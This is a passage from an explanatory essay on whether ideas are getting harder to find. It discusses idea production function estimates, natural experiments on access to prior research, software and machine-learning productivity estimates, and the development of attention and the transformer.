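67 × (1 - 0.974²) ≈ 3.4

For the purpose of separating β from λ, nearly seven decades of data are worth about three independent observations.

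The data are much more informative about the ratio λ/β. If this ratio, r, is 0.32, β is about 3.1 times λ. Each row of the table below fits the long-run growth rates about equally well.

| Assumed λ | Implied β | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | -2.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | -1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | -0.6 |
| 0.32 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the evidence for a low λ is right, φ is therefore higher than -2.1. But φ is positive only if λ is below about 0.32, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by less than a quarter. β is above zero in every row, so φ is below one as long as more research effort does some good. Under that condition, duplication among researchers can't make the American record an example of progress that speeds up by itself.

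Erdil and colleagues also estimated β and λ together, without fixing λ in advance. Their best fit has a β of 5.42 and a λ of 1.33, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. To see how much chance could affect the result, they refitted the model to 100 simulated versions of the data. In six of them, λ was negative, which would mean that hiring researchers slowed progress. Without those six, r was about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

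By the usual statistical standard, the estimate of λ is not distinguishable from zero. On this evidence alone, productivity might have grown just as fast without any increase in research. There are plenty of other reasons to think that research matters, but they come from outside the data, and anyone who uses the figure of 3.1 is relying on them.

A poor measure of research effort could produce the same weak link. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the price of artificial light, which has a long and well-documented history. They gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall in price, and they didn't know how to build a series that counted all the relevant research. The cases they published have the same problem, at least to some degree, because a field's own budget doesn't include the research in other fields that it benefits from.

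Estimates of β may also leave out equipment. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) put the elasticity of substitution between equipment and people in American research at 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that neither easily replaces the other. They conclude that equipment has become scarce relative to researchers. If they're right, a β estimated from the number of researchers alone partly reflects this shortage of equipment.

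### How the choice of yardstick changes φ

The chip and corn results suggested that φ depends on how fast the index of knowledge grows. The idea production function makes the connection exact. Suppose one economist measures knowledge by an index A, and another uses an index B that equals A^k, where k is a positive number. Whenever A rises by 1%, B rises by about k%. The growth rate of B is therefore k times that of A:

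(dB/dt)/B = k θ L^λ A^(-β)

To write the right-hand side in terms of B, note that A = B^(1/k), so A^(-β) = B^(-β/k). Substituting gives

(dB/dt)/B = k θ L^λ B^(-β/k)

This has the same form as the original equation. The scale factor has changed from θ to kθ and λ is the same as before, but β/k has taken the place of β. Hence

φ for B = 1 - β/k

If β is 3.1 and the second index grows four times as fast as the first, switching to the second changes φ from -2.1 to about 0.2. An economist using the first index would report that earlier knowledge hinders research on balance, and one using the second would report that it helps, even though the history and the researchers are the same.

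Economists switch between such indexes. In some growth models, technology multiplies all output, while in others it multiplies only labour. If labour earns two thirds of national income, the second index equals the first raised to the power of 1.5. If β is 3.1 for the first index, φ is -2.1 with that index and about -1.1 with the second. Different measures of technology may also explain part of the gap between productivity and patent studies. If the stock of patents grows several times as fast as productivity, patents will give a higher φ, even if each patent represents the same amount of progress as before.

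Some conclusions are the same with either index. Since k is positive, β/k is positive whenever β is, so an economist who finds φ below one with index A will also find it below one with index B. Economists using different indexes will therefore agree that constant effort leads to slowing percentage growth. But they may disagree about whether φ is above or below zero, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether research is getting easier.

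A more drastic change of measure can change even the conclusion that φ is below one. Suppose index B is the exponential of index A, so that adding one unit to A multiplies B by a fixed factor. If constant research effort adds the same amount to A every year, A's percentage growth rate falls while B's stays constant.

An essay published by the OECD uses American corn to show how the conclusion depends on the way progress is measured. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort in agriculture stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. The same effort produced the same gain in bushels every year, so φ is zero by that measure. But percentage growth fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%, which Bloom and colleagues would count as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

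Guzey, Rischel and colleagues also mainly criticize the choice of units in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, where they rework the chip example. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the yearly output of ideas rose by a factor of 1,155,546. Dividing this by the eighteenfold rise in researchers gives a 64,197-fold increase in research productivity.

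Neither figure is an error. With a φ of 0.8 and rapid growth, the two measures should move in opposite directions. But an exponential curve alone isn't enough to determine how many discoveries produced it.

Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing units between cases. For chips and crops, an idea is a percentage improvement, although crop yields grew more nearly in a straight line. For medicine, an idea is a number of years added to life expectancy, because life expectancy had risen in roughly a straight line. If economists choose the units in which progress has been steady, the number of ideas per year is constant by construction, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises, no matter how fast the field advances.

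This objection is right about the word "idea", and Bloom and colleagues concede much of it in their paper. They call their definition convenient and write that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That narrower question still matters because people's incomes grow by percentages, and a country that needs 20 times as many researchers to maintain the same percentage growth has to pay for them. But their result does not support the claim that scientists have fewer good ideas than their predecessors.

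Another objection concerns the choice of industries. Progress in any one technology is likely to slow at some point, and inventors then turn to something new. Someone studying mechanical gears a century ago could have found steeply falling research productivity without learning anything about the prospects for transistors. Bloom and colleagues had also considered this objection. They measured research productivity across the whole economy, which includes the gains from new technologies, and found a decline there too.

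Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. Their criticism has merit, since economists don't observe productivity directly. They calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for everything else, so every mistake about labour, capital or prices ends up in it. Erdil and colleagues give an example from China. One study, based on official statistics, put productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 at 3.6% a year. A widely used international dataset puts it close to zero, because it uses a higher estimate of China's output in 1978.

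American statistics are less disputed, and the decline in research productivity is so large that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues replaced research spending with counts of researchers in the United States, then in all OECD countries, then with China and Russia included. The decline was about as large or larger each time. These checks support a β above zero if more research effort raises productivity. They can't determine the sign of φ, because they don't establish the value of λ or which measure to use.

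### What happens when researchers gain access to earlier work

A natural experiment avoids the correlation between effort and knowledge by comparing pieces of knowledge within one field. An event outside the researchers' control, such as a court case or a change of employer, makes some pieces easier to use but not others. If later work based on the first group increases relative to work based on the second, the easier access is the likely cause.

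Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern used this approach in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011). They studied biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines, check that they are correctly labelled, and send samples to any qualified laboratory. Scientists tend to deposit their most useful materials, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the centres' contribution. Furman and Stern therefore looked at collections that moved to a centre for unrelated reasons, for instance because funding ran out or the scientist in charge took another job.

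They tracked citations to the articles that had first described the materials and compared them with citations to similar articles whose materials didn't move. After the move, citations rose by at least half relative to the comparison group, and in some estimates they more than doubled. The articles had been available all along, but now other scientists could obtain the materials and trust that they were genuine. A published result may therefore help later researchers much less without its materials than with them.

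The effect combines access with quality control. Scientists may have cited an article more because the cells were easier to get, or because a centre had vouched for them. Both matter to a laboratory that wants to build on earlier work, but they would call for different policies.

Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied legal restrictions on laboratory mice in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). DuPont held rights to two kinds of genetically engineered mice, one that let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue and one that was prone to cancer. In the late 1990s, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that let academic scientists use and share these mice on much easier terms. The study compared them with mice produced by other techniques, which the agreements didn't cover.

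Follow-on research on the newly accessible mice increased significantly. Much of the increase came from scientists who hadn't worked with those mice before and from a wider variety of research topics. This is consistent with the idea that a stock of knowledge is useful partly because different people can combine it with different things. Murray and colleagues also checked whether weaker rights had discouraged scientists from creating new mice, and found no decline.

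Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that restricting access to data on human genes reduced later research on them. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera were both sequencing human genes. The public project released its data without restrictions. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it could charge commercial users for the data and limit how others passed it on. That protection ended once the public project sequenced the same gene, and it had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003.

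Scientific research and product development were later about 20% to 30% lower for genes that Celera had protected, and fewer diagnostic tests were developed for them. Williams checked whether Celera's genes had been less promising to begin with, partly by following the same genes before and after they entered the public domain. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended. A lead of a year or two can evidently last, perhaps because scientists find it easier to continue working on one gene than to switch to another.

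Not all intellectual property seems to hold back later research. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found that patents on human genes had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or product development. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so an applicant's chance of getting a patent depends partly on who handles the application.

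The two results probably differ because the kinds of restriction differed. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, so scientists could read about a patented gene and in practice study it, while Celera's contracts restricted the data themselves. This fits Romer's distinction between using a design to make a product, which a patent prevents, and learning from it, which a patent allows. The shoulders effect depends more on what later researchers can see and use than on the legal form of the restriction.

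Patents can still get in the way when the next invention has to incorporate the previous one. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues studied such a case in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). In 1956, the Bell telephone company settled an antitrust suit with the US government and agreed to license all its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor, which Bell's laboratory had invented. Anyone could already read the patents, so the settlement changed only the cost of using the inventions.

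In the following years, other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by roughly 15% compared with citations to similar patents. The whole increase came from outside the telecommunications industry, much of it from young and small companies. Citations didn't rise within the industry, where Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary. Outsiders had free access to Bell's inventions, but they had little reason to improve a telephone switch when there was almost no one to sell it to.

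The evidence that earlier work helps later work is much firmer in these experiments than in the growth data. The experiments compare two groups of similar materials, genes or patents at the same time, so general trends in funding or research difficulty affect both. This makes it hard to explain the results by anything except access or the quality control and licensing terms that came with it.

None of the percentages is an estimate of φ, and there is no simple way to convert them into one. φ measures how much the production of new ideas changes when the whole stock of knowledge changes by 1%, and nobody knows what percentage of biological knowledge a strain of mice represents. Researchers who could not use one strain still had every other result in biology, so the experiments don't measure what they would lose if a large part of that knowledge disappeared.

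Some of the measured gain may also be work that moved from other topics. For example, suppose that opening access to one strain of mice raised the number of papers on it from 100 to 130 a year, but 20 of the 30 extra papers came from scientists who would otherwise have studied another strain. A field that publishes 1,000 papers a year would then gain only 10, or 1%. A comparison between strains would show an increase of at least 30%, and more if those scientists would otherwise have studied the strains used for comparison.

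The most basic difference between the natural experiments and φ is timing. A natural experiment compares researchers who have access to a piece of knowledge with researchers who don't, while both face the same unsolved problems. φ describes how research productivity changes between an early stage of a field and a later one, when the knowledge stock is larger and the easier problems are gone. The experiments are therefore evidence of a shoulders effect in the cases they cover, but they don't measure the fishing-out effect, which φ also includes.

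## What do estimates from machine learning and other software show?

Economists can measure progress more directly in software than in a whole country, because anyone can run an old program and a new one on the same task. The most precise estimate comes from a chess program and puts φ at about 0.5. For machine learning itself, the evidence is compatible with the shoulders effect outweighing fishing out, or with the reverse.

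### Research effort and benchmark scores

For his master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Tamay Besiroglu collected the top results on 93 machine learning benchmarks, mostly tests of computer vision (getting programs to interpret images) and language processing. He inferred research effort from publications. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun that covers the thesis, he counted the different authors who had published on each topic.

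Besiroglu then fitted a version of the idea production function to these data. In his summary of the thesis, he reports that earlier progress helped later progress, but that crowding among researchers outweighed this effect. Research productivity fell by between 4% and 26%, depending on the subfield and the model he used.

These percentages are probably yearly rates. What's New Under the Sun reports that research effort in computer vision rose about tenfold while progress didn't speed up, so progress per researcher must have fallen by roughly 90% in total, much more than 26%. Over ten years, for example, a 90% fall works out to about 21% a year. The results for language processing and for machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items) were similar.

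The idea production function shows how research productivity can fall even though earlier work helps. Dividing new ideas by the number of researchers gives θ L^(λ-1) A^φ. For small changes, this means

growth of new ideas per researcher = φ × growth of A - (1 - λ) × growth of L

Suppose φ and λ are both 0.5, the knowledge stock grows by 20% a year, and the number of researchers grows by 30%. The larger stock raises each researcher's output by 10% a year and crowding lowers it by 15%, so output per researcher falls by about 5% a year. Productivity measured as percentage progress per researcher falls by about 25% a year, because the 20% growth of the stock is also subtracted.

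In this example, a large part of the fall in productivity comes from the field's rapid hiring. If the number of researchers stayed constant, crowding would get no worse, and each researcher would add more to the stock every year. Falling productivity in a fast-growing field is therefore weak evidence that the remaining problems are harder.

Besiroglu interprets the shoulders effect as a result of reuse, since machine learning researchers can often apply a method devised for one problem to another. Cheaper chips or better programming tools could also have made later researchers more productive, and benchmark scores and author counts are not enough to distinguish these causes.

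Benchmarks also have a ceiling. A program that labels 98% of images correctly can gain only two more percentage points, so its progress in points has to slow even if research is no harder than before. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, deal with this by converting accuracy, P, into an index with no upper limit:

A = P / (1 - P)

An accuracy of 50% gives an index of 1, 90% gives 9 and 99% gives 99. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the index by 11, while going from 50% to 59% multiplies it by only 1.44. The conversion is reasonable, because removing nine tenths of the remaining errors is usually a bigger achievement than getting a few more easy cases right. But other conversions are possible, and they would give late progress more or less weight and so change φ.

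### The estimate from computer chess

Chess programmers don't have this problem, because a program's rating has no fixed maximum. Erdil and colleagues estimated φ for Stockfish, the open-source chess program, from 255 measurements of its playing strength. They converted its Elo rating, a score based on results against other players, into algorithmic efficiency. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because they estimated that it was worth as much as doubling the computation.

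They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing Stockfish. Unlike American research spending and productivity, testing effort and efficiency didn't grow closely together, so they could estimate β and λ separately.

The best fit has a β of 0.476, a λ of 0.392 and a return to research, r, of about 0.825. This puts φ, which is 1 minus β, at about 0.52. The standard error of β is 0.066, so β is more than seven standard errors above zero and φ is more than seven below one.

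These numbers imply that when Stockfish's efficiency doubles, the same amount of testing adds 44% more efficiency per year in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls by 28%. Restoring the original rate takes about 2.3 times as many tests, because doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%.

Chess programmers usually measure progress in Elo points, and by that measure research is getting harder. A given percentage gain in efficiency adds a fixed number of points, so the same number of tests yields 28% fewer points per year after each doubling of efficiency, even though φ is clearly positive.

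Erdil and colleagues checked whether testing effort had any effect on progress. If it had none, they would have seen a link this strong only about four times in a thousand. They also fitted the model with and without an effect of testing to the first 80% of the data, then used both versions to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times more probable under the version with an effect. They still consider this weaker evidence than they would like, because a different model might overturn it.

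The estimate of φ also depends on how one calculates r. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing effort grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. With a λ of 0.392, this would raise φ from 0.52 to 0.84.

Dividing the two growth rates gives an accurate estimate of r only when both series grow steadily, and on the fitted model Stockfish was far from steady growth. With an r of 0.825, growth of 23% a year in testing can sustain growth of only about 19% a year in efficiency, so most of the 55% growth in efficiency was temporary. Dividing the rates treats all of that growth as permanent and so overestimates the returns to research.

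Test counts are an unusual measure of effort because they mainly reflect how much computation is available for trying out changes, and they leave out the people who think of the changes. If the number of tests doubled but the number of developers didn't, the developers might use the extra tests on less promising ideas. A λ of 0.39 may then mean that more testing is a poor substitute for good ideas, not that chess programmers get in one another's way.

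### Four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other fields:

- Computer vision, where algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The number of trials needed to reach a given level halved about every 11 months between 2015 and 2019.
- SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their efficiency doubled about every 2 years between 1997 and 2018.
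- Linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as limited time or materials. Solvers became about nine times as efficient between 1998 and 2018, which is a doubling every 6.3 years.

For each field, Erdil and colleagues used a single average rate of progress and measured effort by the number of different authors who had published on the subject. Because one rate can't determine both β and λ, they used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of values considered plausible in advance (the prior) and narrows it with the data.

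The table shows their results converted to φ. The brackets give the range that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the model is right. For Stockfish, which had no prior, the brackets give a 90% confidence interval calculated from the standard errors. The last row gives the prior for the other four fields.

| Software | β | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.476 | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) |
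| Computer vision | 0.985 | 0.02 (-3.05 to 0.78) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.023 | -0.02 (-2.91 to 0.79) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 0.648 | 0.35 (-1.89 to 0.86) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1.290 | -0.29 (-3.95 to 0.75) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| Prior, before any data | 1 | 0 (-11.7 to 0.92) | 1 (0.03 to 37.5) |

For all four fields, the range for φ includes both positive and negative values, so these results don't establish whether the shoulders effect outweighs fishing out. The central values for computer vision and reinforcement learning are close to zero, but they are little evidence that the two effects cancel, because the prior was already centred on zero and the data hardly moved it.

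The prior also allowed only positive values of β, so φ had to come out below one. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues, and a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, for the claim that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself when research effort is constant. Of the five fields in the table, the data support that claim only for chess, and Erdil and colleagues assumed it from the start for the other four.

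The data were more informative about r. In computer vision, for example, the range narrowed from 0.03–37.5 to 0.82–2.42. As with the American data, average growth rates are enough for a rough estimate of r. But the result for chess shows how far off such an estimate can be, and the other four fields had too few measurements to check.

The results for these fields depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people who wrote papers that a database tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Few people worked on that combination in 2012, so the count started low and grew fast. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors rose by almost 90% a year.

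If many of the new authors had already been working on computer vision with other methods, the relevant workforce might instead have grown tenfold over the decade, or about 26% a year. The same progress would then give an r of about 4, which raises φ from 0.31 to 0.75 if λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this assumption and that the data are too scarce to settle it.

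Another weakness of the figure for SAT solvers is that its two-year doubling time is closer to an upper limit than a measurement. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a study which found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. If algorithms improved faster than hardware, r would be higher than the table shows.

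A single number may not be enough to describe efficiency, even if the measurement is careful. Some improvements save a larger share of computation on big problems than on small ones, and others help with only some of the problems in a field. An index based on one benchmark can therefore rise quickly while progress on harder tasks is slow.

### Computation as an input to research

Author counts also leave out equipment. Machine learning researchers usually test an idea by training a model, so the number of ideas they can try depends on how much computation they have.

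Besiroglu and colleagues measured the contribution of computation using 136 published models for two tasks, classifying images and locating objects in them. For each model, they estimated how much it improved on the standard models of its time and how much computation its final training run used. They also estimated the research team's skill, using a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from information about its authors.

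Combining the two tasks, they found that a 1% increase in computation was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and a 1% increase in the team's skill and size with about 0.28% to 0.30% more. From the estimates for the separate and combined tasks, they calculated that a laboratory seeking the most progress for its money would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computation. American universities typically spend 3% to 20% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment.

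These figures can't be converted into φ. Besiroglu and colleagues compared papers from the same year, whose authors could all draw on roughly the same published knowledge. This isolates the contributions of computation and skill well, but it removes the differences in knowledge that one could use to estimate φ.

The estimate for computation may also include gains that didn't come from better research. Training a larger model for longer usually makes it more accurate, even without a new idea. Besiroglu and colleagues measured progress by accuracy and counted only the final training run, so part of what they attribute to more productive research may be the direct effect of using more computation in that run. Their data leave out the trial runs in which researchers compare ideas. If the ratio of trial runs to final runs varies from paper to paper, this omission will lower the estimate, because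 random errors in measuring an input make its effect look weaker.

Besiroglu's thesis has a similar problem. Benchmark scores rise when researchers train larger models, so some of the progress he compared with the number of authors came from computation. Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure in this respect, but researchers need computation to discover more efficient algorithms, so leaving computation out of research effort can still bias estimates of φ.

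The following example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 50% a year, the number of researchers by 20% and the computation available for experiments by 100%. Let the exponents be 0.3 for researchers and 0.15 for computation, close to the estimates for the two vision tasks together. For efficiency to keep growing steadily, the drag from a larger knowledge stock must equal the push from both inputs:

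β × 50% = 0.3 × 20% + 0.15 × 100% = 21%

This gives a β of 0.42 and a φ of 0.58. Someone who counted only the researchers would put the push at 6%, β at 0.12 and φ at 0.88. This would credit earlier ideas with progress that came from more computation. If they also had to estimate λ, the exponent for researchers, from the data, some of the error would show up as too high a value for λ.

However, more computation doesn't always mean more useful experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a version of the idea production function in which researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest current models. What counts as an input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford:

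E = x × (research computation / computation for training the largest model)

Here x is the factor by which testing ideas on smaller models reduces the computation needed. If a company can reliably predict the result of a full-size experiment from one that uses a thousandth of the computation, x is 1,000.

A company with five times as much computation for research as it uses to train its largest model can run 5,000 useful experiments if x is 1,000. If it then doubles its research computation but trains its largest model with ten times as much computation as before, it can run only 1,000. More efficient algorithms don't raise this number, because they increase the effective computation for research and for the largest model in the same proportion.

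On this account, counting only researchers could make the estimate of φ too low rather than too high. Progress would slow because each researcher could run fewer relevant experiments, and an economist without data on computation might attribute the slowdown to fishing out. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, cover five decades. They model AI output as depending on computation with an exponent of 0.2 and on people with an exponent of 0.8. They took these exponents from American industry accounts, in which research companies spend about 80% of their value added on wages and benefits, rather than fitting them to AI progress. They compared the model with counts of papers and patents, with several benchmarks, and with an index of top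 results on 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

With an exponent of 0.2, each doubling of computing resources raises output by about 15%, so it takes five doublings to double output if nothing else changes. This helps explain why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. The benchmark measures rose faster than papers and patents, doubling roughly every 2.5 to 3 years.

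Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the benchmarks may have risen faster because a growing share of the world's computation went to AI. As a rough sign, they note that revenue at Nvidia, which makes chips commonly used for AI, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. A shoulders effect could have contributed too, but their model has no term for accumulated knowledge. They say that research productivity might have been growing exponentially. Their results are good evidence that people and computation both matter, but very little evidence about φ.

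### Ideas and researchers from other fields

A complete count of a field's own researchers and computers would still leave out outside help, such as the neural-network methods that Stockfish adopted in 2020. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for rare, large jumps, so it treats Stockfish's 2020 gain mostly as good luck.

Outside ideas can raise the estimate of φ. Let B stand for the knowledge in neighbouring fields, and suppose that new ideas in a field depend on both stocks:

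dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ B^μ

The exponent μ (mu) measures how strongly outside discoveries help the field. If both stocks grow at the same rate, B rises in proportion to A, and the last two terms behave like A^(φ+μ). With a φ of 0.2 and a μ of 0.3, someone who had data only on A and L would estimate a φ of 0.5. That estimate would describe the past correctly, but it would overstate the field's progress if neighbouring fields stopped making discoveries.

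Whether this is an error depends on how broad a field one is studying. Someone interested only in chess programming should treat neural networks as outside help, but someone interested in all of computer science should count them as part of the knowledge stock and also count the researchers who developed them. Machine learning researchers borrow from other subfields so often that estimates for a single subfield are hard to interpret.

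Researchers also tend to choose fields that look promising. When neural networks began to recognize images well, many people had a reason to move into computer vision. Effort and progress would have risen together even if the newcomers had contributed little. This correlation makes λ look larger than it is. For given growth rates of effort and knowledge, a larger λ implies a larger β, so φ looks smaller than it is.

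The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A company may hire more researchers because progress has stalled, and additional researchers will then appear to achieve little. A natural experiment, such as a cut in research grants for unrelated reasons, could separate cause from effect. Erdil and colleagues looked for a natural experiment for Stockfish but didn't find a convincing one with enough data.

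### Estimates for language models

Some newer models of AI progress reuse these results instead of estimating φ again. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes an r of about 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues. It combines this with a λ of 0.4:

β = λ / r = 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32

This implies a φ of 0.68. The paper uses the letter φ for the parameter called β here, so mistaking its value of 0.32 for the exponent on the knowledge stock would make the shoulders effect look much weaker than the model assumes. The paper allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β. If the range is centred on 0.32, β lies between about 0.1 and 1, and φ between about 0 and 0.9.

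Agreement between such models and the original estimates isn't independent support for either. The original estimates also aren't fully independent of one another, because Besiroglu wrote the 2020 thesis and co-wrote the chess estimate and the study of computation in computer vision.

For language models, the rate of progress is easier to find than the effort behind it. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months, the same pace that Erdil and colleagues used for computer vision. Over that period, r would be about 1.3 if effective research effort had doubled every year, or about 2.7 if it had doubled every two years. Calculating φ from r would also require λ, which can't be determined from these two averages.

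AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would most like the companies to publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in company laboratories and how research spending is divided among staff, data, computation for experiments and computation for running AI models that assist with research. They also ask what share of technical advances AI systems produce, because a count of human researchers leaves out the work that AI now does.

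## How did attention and the transformer spread beyond translation?

An estimate of φ combines the effects of thousands of improvements, so it can't show how any one of them helped later researchers. The history of the transformer shows this for one improvement. Researchers, most of them at Google, published the design for machine translation in 2017, and others have since adapted it to general text, images, proteins and robots. Each time, they reused much of the design or its methods but also had to invent something new. It is often hard to tell how much of the gain came from the transformer and how much from more data and computation.

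### The problem that attention solved

In early neural translation programs, an encoder turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Both were recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary from each word to the next. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so long sentences lost a lot of detail and their translations were much worse.

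Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder kept a separate vector for each source word. In a step called attention, the decoder scored all these vectors for relevance before producing each word of the translation, then took an average that gave more weight to the relevant ones.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" compared programs with and without attention, trained on the same English and French text, by their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. When the training sentences had up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. A program with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, which was still higher than the program without attention trained on sentences of up to 50.

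Moses, an established system that translated phrase by phrase, still did better, with a score of 33.3. The neural programs' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language, which explains much of the gap. On sentences containing only those words, the best attention program scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6.

*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) breaks down the gains for English to German. Reversing the source sentence added 1.3 points, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, added 1.4. Attention then added 2.8, the largest single improvement, though the two simpler changes together added about as much.

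### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes attention in terms of queries, keys and values. All three are vectors that the network calculates from the words, using matrices of numbers it learns in training. The query represents the information to look for when processing the current word. Each word's key determines how well that word matches the query, and its value holds the information that word contributes.

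The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives one score per word.
2. Divide each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
3. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.
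4. Multiply each value by its weight and add them up.

In matrix form, with one row for each query, key or value:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the scores of three words are 2, 1 and 0 after the second step. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2.

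The division in the second step keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Longer keys give larger scores, because more products go into each sum. The original transformer used keys with 64 entries, so it divided by 8. Without the division, the scores in the example would have been 16, 8 and 0, and the first word would have received more than 99.9% of the weight. Small changes to the scores would then have had almost no effect on the output, making it hard for the network to learn better scores.

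This calculation works on any collection of vectors, whether or not they represent language, so researchers in other fields could use it once they found a way to turn their data into vectors.

### What the transformer kept and what it removed

Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and the division into encoder and decoder, but removed recurrence. Their design uses self-attention, which passes information directly between the words of a sentence. They also adopted parts from other work, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and had helped researchers train very deep networks for image recognition.

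Attention by itself ignores word order, which recurrence had captured, so "Attention Is All You Need" added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector based on its position in the sentence. It also ran eight attention calculations side by side in each layer so that they could pick up different relationships between words.

Without recurrence, the network could process all the words of a training sentence at once. A recurrent network needs 50 consecutive steps for a 50-word sentence, while the number of steps in a self-attention layer doesn't depend on length. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. However, self-attention computes a score for every pair of words, so 50 words require 2,500 scores, and a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many.

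The table compares results for translation from English to German. An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models.

| Model | Main operation | BLEU | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | recurrence | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| ConvS2S | convolution | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | convolution | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, small | attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
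| Transformer, large | attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The small transformer took 12 hours to train on eight graphics chips. It beat every earlier system with about a third of the computation of the rival in the table that used the least. From English to French, however, it scored only 38.1, below ConvS2S at 40.5. The large version trained for three and a half days and scored 41.8 (one passage in the paper gives 41.0), using about a fifth of the computation of the best earlier single model.

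### Language models

Language modelling was close to translation, the transformer's original task, so researchers had to change little. In 2018, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT by keeping only the decoder and training it to predict the next word in thousands of books. Later that year, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google built BERT from the encoder alone. They hid some of the words in a text and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides.

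The main novelty of GPT and BERT was their training method, and even that had precedents in recurrent networks. After a short second round of training for each task, GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tasks. BERT raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of such tasks, by 7.7 percentage points to 80.5%.

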